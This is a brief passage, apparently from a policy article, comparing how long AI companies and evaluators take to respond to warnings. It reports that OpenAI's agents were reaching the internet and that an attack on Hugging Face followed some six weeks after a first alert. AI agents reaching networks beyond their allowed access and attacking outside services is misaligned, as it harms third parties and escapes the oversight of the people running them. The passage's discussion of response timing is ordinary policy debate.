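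Anthropic's 14 days are short for this. METR needed 11 weeks just to study how fast the company was moving, about as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. But even a few weeks can matter if staff use them to follow up a warning. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first alert that its agents were reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face, but it spent them running more tests.
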